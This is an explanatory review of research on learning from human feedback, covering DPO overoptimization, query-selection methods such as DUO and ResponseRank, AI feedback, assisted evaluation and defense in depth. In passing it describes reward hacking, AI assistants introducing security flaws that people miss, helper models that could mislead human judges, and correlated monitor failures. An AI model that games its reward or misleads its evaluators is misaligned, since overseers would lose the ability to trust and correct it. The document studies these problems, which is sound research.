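Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. With a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the starting model, the best policy raises or lowers the probability of each reply according to its reward. DPO reverses this relationship and calculates a reply's reward from the policy. The reward is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's new probability to its old one, plus a constant that cancels when two replies answer the same prompt.

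They then put these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. If λ is 1 and training doubles the probability of reply A while halving that of reply B, the formula gives odds of four to one, or an 80% chance, that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels.

The policy therefore also serves as a reward model. It uses the same formula and the same limited labels, so it can be wrong in the same ways. According to Aouad and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that direct methods also improve and then get worse. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes overoptimization as a known weakness of DPO that can leave a model worse than it was before training. The paper proposes a cautious ensemble of policies as a remedy but proves its main guarantee only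 for problems small enough to list every case in a table.

Removing the reward model may make some problems worse. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO is especially prone to favoring long replies and overfitting noisy labels. It attributes both problems to losing the smoothing effect of a separate reward model.

Standard DPO also uses a fixed dataset. If the starting model almost never writes the best kind of reply, almost none of the labels will cover it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that cutting the error to a tenth can take a hundred times as many labels if all the replies come from the starting model. They also proved that it takes only a fixed number of extra labels if the updated policy writes fresh replies in each round. Fresh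 replies also did better in their experiments. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so it addresses missing data but not misspecification.

### Whether the two papers disagree

Casper and colleagues class misgeneralization and reward hacking as fundamental problems, but the timing of fresh labels and the drift from joint training as tractable ones. Kaufmann and colleagues describe fresh labels, ensembles and limits on the policy as "solutions" to overoptimization. The two papers draw on much of the same evidence, including the work of Gao, Tien and McKinney, though their positions seem to conflict. Kaufmann and colleagues say that a good policy often does not need a perfectly accurate reward model, which is consistent with the true score rising before it falls during optimization. Casper and colleagues accept that RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared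 with handwritten rewards.

Kaufmann and colleagues differ from Casper and colleagues mainly on what counts as a solution. Kaufmann's group counts methods that lead to better policies, while Casper's group counts only methods that remove the problem. The method in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues led to better policies but did not remove the problem. The looser standard is reasonable when people can notice and correct a system's errors, and the stricter one is reasonable when a single failure would be catastrophic.

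The word "fundamental" does suggest that something other than RLHF would avoid the problem, but the evidence supports Casper and colleagues less well on this point. DPO falls outside their definition of RLHF, which requires a reward model, yet it overoptimizes too. The problem seems to come from optimizing any imperfect measure learned from limited data.

### What theory cannot yet guarantee

Almost all the proofs behind the survey's mathematical guarantees assume that the true reward, or whatever else an algorithm has to learn, is among the possibilities the algorithm considers, which rules out much misspecification. They also assume that rewards have an upper limit. Without one, if a reply wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so training has no natural stopping point.

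For fixed datasets, the survey describes a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy optimized for the best-fitting reward can fail, while the error is bounded for a policy chosen to maximize the lowest plausible value. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, but it also contains the factor exp(2HR), where H is the number of steps and R is the largest possible reward. With ten steps and a largest reward of 1, that factor is about 485 million, so the bound is of little practical use even for a short task.

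Kaufmann and colleagues see weakening such assumptions, while keeping both the guarantees and computationally efficient algorithms, as a primary challenge for theory. Some existing algorithms start with a list of every possible policy and remove the bad ones. With four possible actions in each of 50 situations, that list would start with about 10^30 policies. Other algorithms rely on an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that solves a hard optimization problem in one step. Kaufmann and colleagues see promise in work by Wang and colleagues, who adapt ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms to preferences, and by Wu and Sun. But Wu and Sun still assume that both the rewards and the workings of the environment are linear, which is true of few real tasks.

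## Scaling feedback to more data and harder tasks

RLHF faces two limits as developers apply it to more data and harder tasks. Labeling takes time and money, so developers want to learn more from each label. Some tasks are also too hard for people to judge, and more labels don't help with these because many will be wrong. Almost anyone can compare two clips of a robot pouring tea, but few people, however well paid, can tell which of two long proofs has a gap.

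### Choosing informative queries

A pairwise comparison gives at most one bit of information, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes, and it gives less when the answer is predictable. If one clip has a 90% chance of winning, the answer carries less than half a bit on average. Developers therefore look for queries whose answers they can't predict. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey calls uncertainty arguably one of the most important factors in choosing a query. It also considers whether the clips come from the current policy, how much the queries in a batch differ, and how easy each one is to answer. The April 2024 version lists about twenty selection methods and marks only two as accounting for ease.

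Uncertainty about which clip a person will prefer can come from randomness in the person's choice or from disagreement between reward models, and only disagreement makes a query useful. Suppose a developer trains three reward models on the same labels. For one pair of clips, all three predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer the left clip. For another pair, they predict 10%, 50% and 90%. The average is 50% both times. The person's answer for the first pair will provide almost no new information, because all three models already treat the choice as a coin toss. The answer for the second pair helps to show which models are wrong, since their predictions can't all be right. If the three models are equally credible, the expected gain is about 0.35 bits for the second pair and zero for the first.

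*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which Kaufmann coauthored, uses this distinction to choose queries about robots. It starts from recordings of past behavior and calculates how likely the current policy would be to take the recorded actions. It ignores recordings with below-average likelihood and favors those far above average, because feedback on behavior the robot has moved past, such as falling over before it learned to walk, helps it little.

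DUO then cuts the chosen recordings into clips, pairs them at random and drops every pair for which all its reward models predict the same preference. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, which would be 80 percentage points for the disputed pair above. Finally, it groups similar pairs and selects one pair from each group for feedback. Two pairs count as similar if the reward model predicts similar differences in reward from moment to moment, so clips that look different can still be redundant.

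DUO beat five rival methods on most of seven simulated tasks, using simulated labels. When a robot arm had to open a door, all the methods ended at a similar level, but DUO needed about 2,760 queries while its rivals used almost their whole budget. The paper gives that budget as 5,000 in the text and 4,000 in a figure, so the saving was about 45% or about 31%. DUO also spread its queries over a longer part of training, which could have explained its advantage. When the researchers gave the rivals a similar schedule on a four-legged walking task, the rivals improved but still did worse than DUO.

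Feng and colleagues also had one person, who already knew the task, teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. After 150 queries, the robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with an older method, PEBBLE, hardly stood up. The ten trials tested only one trained robot for each method, so luck in training could account for some of the difference.

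Concentrating on the current policy also means that the reward model learns most about that policy's behavior, and McKinney and colleagues' results suggest that such a model may work poorly for training a new policy.

### Making queries easy to answer

A simulated labeler can detect a difference in reward that no person would see. According to *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), people often can't tell apart clips chosen because an ensemble disagrees about them. DUO also relies on ensemble disagreement, so it may have the same problem with real labelers. The 2022 study let people skip difficult queries and included more randomly chosen ones.

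When labelers skip pairs they can't tell apart, they avoid giving bad labels but still spend time viewing those pairs. In an experiment for *DAPPER* (2025), a method that looks for queries people can tell apart, participants could not distinguish about 60% of the most similar pairs, so viewing 1,000 such pairs would produce only about 400 labels. When participants did see a difference, more than 80% of their answers were correct even for the most similar pairs, and all were correct once the difference was large enough.

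*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which Kaufmann also coauthored, has a labeler look at two pairs of clips, say which pair is easier to tell apart, and then pick the better clip in that pair only. If choosing between a smooth pour and a spill is easier than choosing between two smooth pours, the labeler probably prefers the smooth pour to the spill by a wide margin. The answer therefore gives some information about how strong a preference is, and the labeler can skip the harder comparison. The researchers report faster learning than with earlier methods, and queries that were easier to answer, on tasks where simulated robots moved or handled objects.

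The labeler has to watch four clips to give two answers, which provides no more bits than two ordinary comparisons. Any advantage has to come from more reliable answers or from the extra information about preference strength. That information also depends on how people understand the question. For example, a clip of a robot pouring with its left hand is easy to tell apart from one of it pouring with its right, but a person may not care which hand it uses.

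Researchers have also applied query selection to chatbots, which Feng and colleagues left to future work in the DUO paper. *ActiveUltraFeedback* describes a system that collects several answers to each prompt from different language models, estimates how good each answer is and how uncertain that estimate is, and picks the pair predicted to be most informative. Two of its selection methods favor pairs with a clear difference in quality. Such pairs are less likely to be mislabeled, although choosing them seems to conflict with asking about close calls.

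### Learning how strong a preference is

In Casper and colleagues' example, evaluators prefer option A to option B 60% of the time, but only by a margin of 1, and prefer B the other 40% of the time by a margin of 9. A developer who knew only how often each option won would pick A, while one who also knew the margins would see that B is better by 3 on average (0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 3). The example illustrates how knowing the strength of preferences could help, but it is not a result from a method that learns it.

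Developers could ask people to rate how strongly they prefer an option, but Casper and colleagues note that people find it harder to give a number than to choose between two options, and that their numbers are less consistent. They class this tradeoff between rich and efficient feedback as fundamental. In ResponseRank (December 2025), Kaufmann and colleagues try to avoid the extra work by inferring preference strength from data a developer may already have. For example, people often answer faster when they have a strong preference, and they agree with each other more often when one option is clearly better.

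Such signs are hard to compare across people. A quick reader may take two seconds on a close comparison, while a slow reader takes four on an obvious one. ResponseRank therefore compares response times only within a group of similar cases, such as the answers of one labeler, and uses only their order. It assumes that a faster answer within the group means a stronger preference, but makes no assumption about how much stronger.

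Suppose a labeler answers three queries in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank ranks them in that order, from strongest preference to weakest, and adds an imaginary entry with a strength of 0 at the bottom. The reward model predicts the strength of each preference as the score of the chosen option minus the score of the rejected one. Training then makes the observed ranking as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the places in a ranking from the top down. The chance that an entry takes the next place is

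exp(its strength) / (sum of exp(strength) over all the entries not yet ranked).

With predicted strengths of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the three picks have probabilities of about 0.50, 0.51 and 0.62, so the whole ranking has a probability of 16%. If the model scored all the options equally, the probability would be 1 in 24, or about 4%. The imaginary entry, with its strength of zero, makes the model learn which option is better as well as by how much. If the model scores a rejected option above the chosen one, the predicted strength is negative and falls below the imaginary entry, which should rank last. For a group with only one query, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so developers can also include labels with no information about strength.

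In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched a standard reward model with 61–83% of the data. The researchers gave each simulated group of answers its own speed and tried several assumptions about how people choose. The advantage was largest when response times closely tracked preference strength and smallest when they were noisy. Shuffling the times made the results notably worse, which indicates that ResponseRank was learning from them.

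Results on real data were mixed. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, with four labels per comparison. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. When ResponseRank used agreement among the four labelers as its sign of preference strength, its accuracy was 3.0 percentage points higher than the standard model's, and it matched that model with about 30% fewer pairs.

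Measuring agreement between annotators costs nothing extra if a developer already collects several labels for each comparison, as MultiPref did. A developer who normally buys one label for each of 100 pairs would have to buy 280 labels to get four on each of 70 pairs. The finding therefore shows how to get more out of a dataset with several labels per comparison, but it doesn't show that collecting such a dataset is the cheapest way to train a reward model.

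Response time, which had motivated the method, performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because MultiPref's labelers also had to rate their preferences, sort them into categories and justify them, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. Using labelers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" improved the result by 0.6 points, but a difference at least that large would appear about two times in five even if the method had no effect (p = 0.414).

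In a control with random strength rankings, ResponseRank still did better than the standard model on test data from MultiPref itself. Some of the improvement there evidently came from the new training objective reducing overfitting. Random rankings brought no such benefit on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain is better evidence that strength information helps.

The researchers also trained policies in four simulated control tasks, using the true difference in reward to indicate preference strength, a more accurate signal than any labeler could supply. The policies generally improved, but with only five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error. Kaufmann and colleagues have not yet used ResponseRank to train a chatbot's policy, which they call important future work.

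### Work that people cannot judge

All these methods assume that people can recognize better work. In the survey, Kaufmann and colleagues say that RLHF without further aids is limited to tasks that people can reliably judge. They cite Hosking and colleagues, who found that people give too little weight to factual accuracy in their preferences and notice fewer factual errors when text sounds assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found early signs that training on such preferences makes a model more assertive.

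Giving people more time doesn't necessarily make them better at judging hard tasks. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. In another study they cite, people overlooked security flaws that an AI assistant had introduced into code. They class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental and expect it to be worse for systems that outperform people, because nobody knows how to model the mistakes evaluators will make.

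Kaufmann and colleagues propose three directions for such tasks: AI feedback, AI-assisted evaluation and assistance games.

### AI feedback and assisted evaluation

With AI feedback, a language model compares the outputs instead of a person, usually following written instructions. This makes labels much cheaper, but whether it makes them better depends on the judge. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which people and AI judges disagreed in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. A 22% rate is no worse than the disagreement between labelers in the early language model projects, but 46% on a yes-or-no question would be close to guessing. If the task is hard enough, people can't tell from a disagreement which side is wrong.

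AI labels may also share errors, and collecting more labels from one model doesn't remove its biases. Casper and colleagues add that AI feedback can't be a complete solution to alignment, because someone first has to make sure the AI judge is aligned.

Anthropic was already using AI feedback in 2022. In its Constitutional AI method, a model judged which replies were less harmful according to written principles, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Kaufmann coauthored, summarizes existing preference labels as written principles.

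In mathematics and programming, laboratories can often compute the reward without a judge. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes using such checks for reasoning tasks and learned reward models for general requests. For R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same project, the company avoided learned reward models because of the risk of reward hacking. Automatic checks and AI judges are now a normal part of training language models, but laboratories publish too little for outsiders to tell how much of the training still depends on human labels.

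Automatic checks also have gaps. Code can pass every test and still be insecure, and a program that checks only a proof's final answer can miss a wrong argument. No simple program can decide whether medical advice is tactful. Developers still need human or AI judgment for such qualities.

In assisted evaluation, a person gets help but makes the final decision. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Checking a specific claim, such as "the summary gets the date wrong", is easier than searching a whole text for errors. Debate, a more ambitious proposal, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The helper can still mislead the person or leave out the most important flaw.

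Better displays can also help people give feedback. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a notice from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), describes a 2025 study by Kompatscher and colleagues in which people used an interactive display to judge whole groups of movements at once. Simulated skeletons trained on this feedback performed up to 60% better than when people spent the same time on side-by-side comparisons, though few people took part. Because people can judge movement fairly well without help, the study is stronger evidence that such tools save time than that they let people judge work beyond their ability.

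### Assistance games

Ordinary RLHF trains the policy to maximize the reward model's score as if that score were the goal. In an assistance game, a person and an agent act together to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The agent considers a range of possible goals, learns from what the person does and says, and can ask a question when the answer is worth the interruption.

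Suppose a robot is 70% sure that someone wants tea and 30% sure that they want coffee. The right drink is worth 10 points and the wrong one is worth 0. If the robot makes tea without asking, it can expect 7 points. If it asks first and the interruption subtracts 1 point, it gets 9. In cases like this, it should ask unless the interruption subtracts more than 3 points. A robot that only maximized a learned score would make tea every time. An agent that is uncertain about the goal also has a reason to let a person correct it or switch it off.

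The benefit depends on the person giving useful answers. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a person would prefer plan A to plan B if they understood both, but the plans are so complicated that the person picks the right one only 60% of the time. If the person says B, the agent should still be about 61% sure that A is right. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the agent would choose A whatever the person said, so asking is pointless. The agent also has to know how unreliable the person is, which is hard to find out because of the calibration problem for the rationality coefficient.

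Casper and colleagues also discuss assistance games, but mainly as a way to analyze RLHF. Researchers can use this framework to compare ways of asking questions, or to study how patterns of human error affect the team's performance.

### Independent safeguards and disclosure

Most of the survey's directions aim to improve feedback or make better use of it. Casper and colleagues also discuss better feedback, but put more weight on limiting the damage when it fails. They recommend defense in depth, which means using several safety measures that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Besides using RLHF, a developer might train a model against deliberately hostile prompts, flag unusual inputs, examine the model's internal workings and commission outside audits.

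The benefit of combining safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous outputs, 0.1% get past all three when their failures are independent, but 10% do when they all miss the same outputs. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to achieve, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other machine learning methods. For instance, an AI judge and an AI monitor built from the same language model may well miss the same mistakes.

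Casper and colleagues also want companies that train models for high-stakes uses to disclose how they did it. Companies would describe how they chose and trained their evaluators, how they selected the examples, what kind of feedback they collected and how consistent it was. They would also explain whether the reward model treated disagreement as noise, report tests of the reward model and the policy, and list the failures they expect and how they plan to monitor them. If publishing these details could help others build dangerous systems, companies could disclose them privately to auditors.

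Disclosure would let outsiders check for many of the problems in both papers, such as a reward model that treats minority preferences as errors, though it doesn't make a model safer by itself. The list dates from 2023 and mainly covers human feedback. For a model that learned largely from AI judges and automatic checks, auditors would also need to know which model did the judging, what instructions it followed and how often people checked its judgments.
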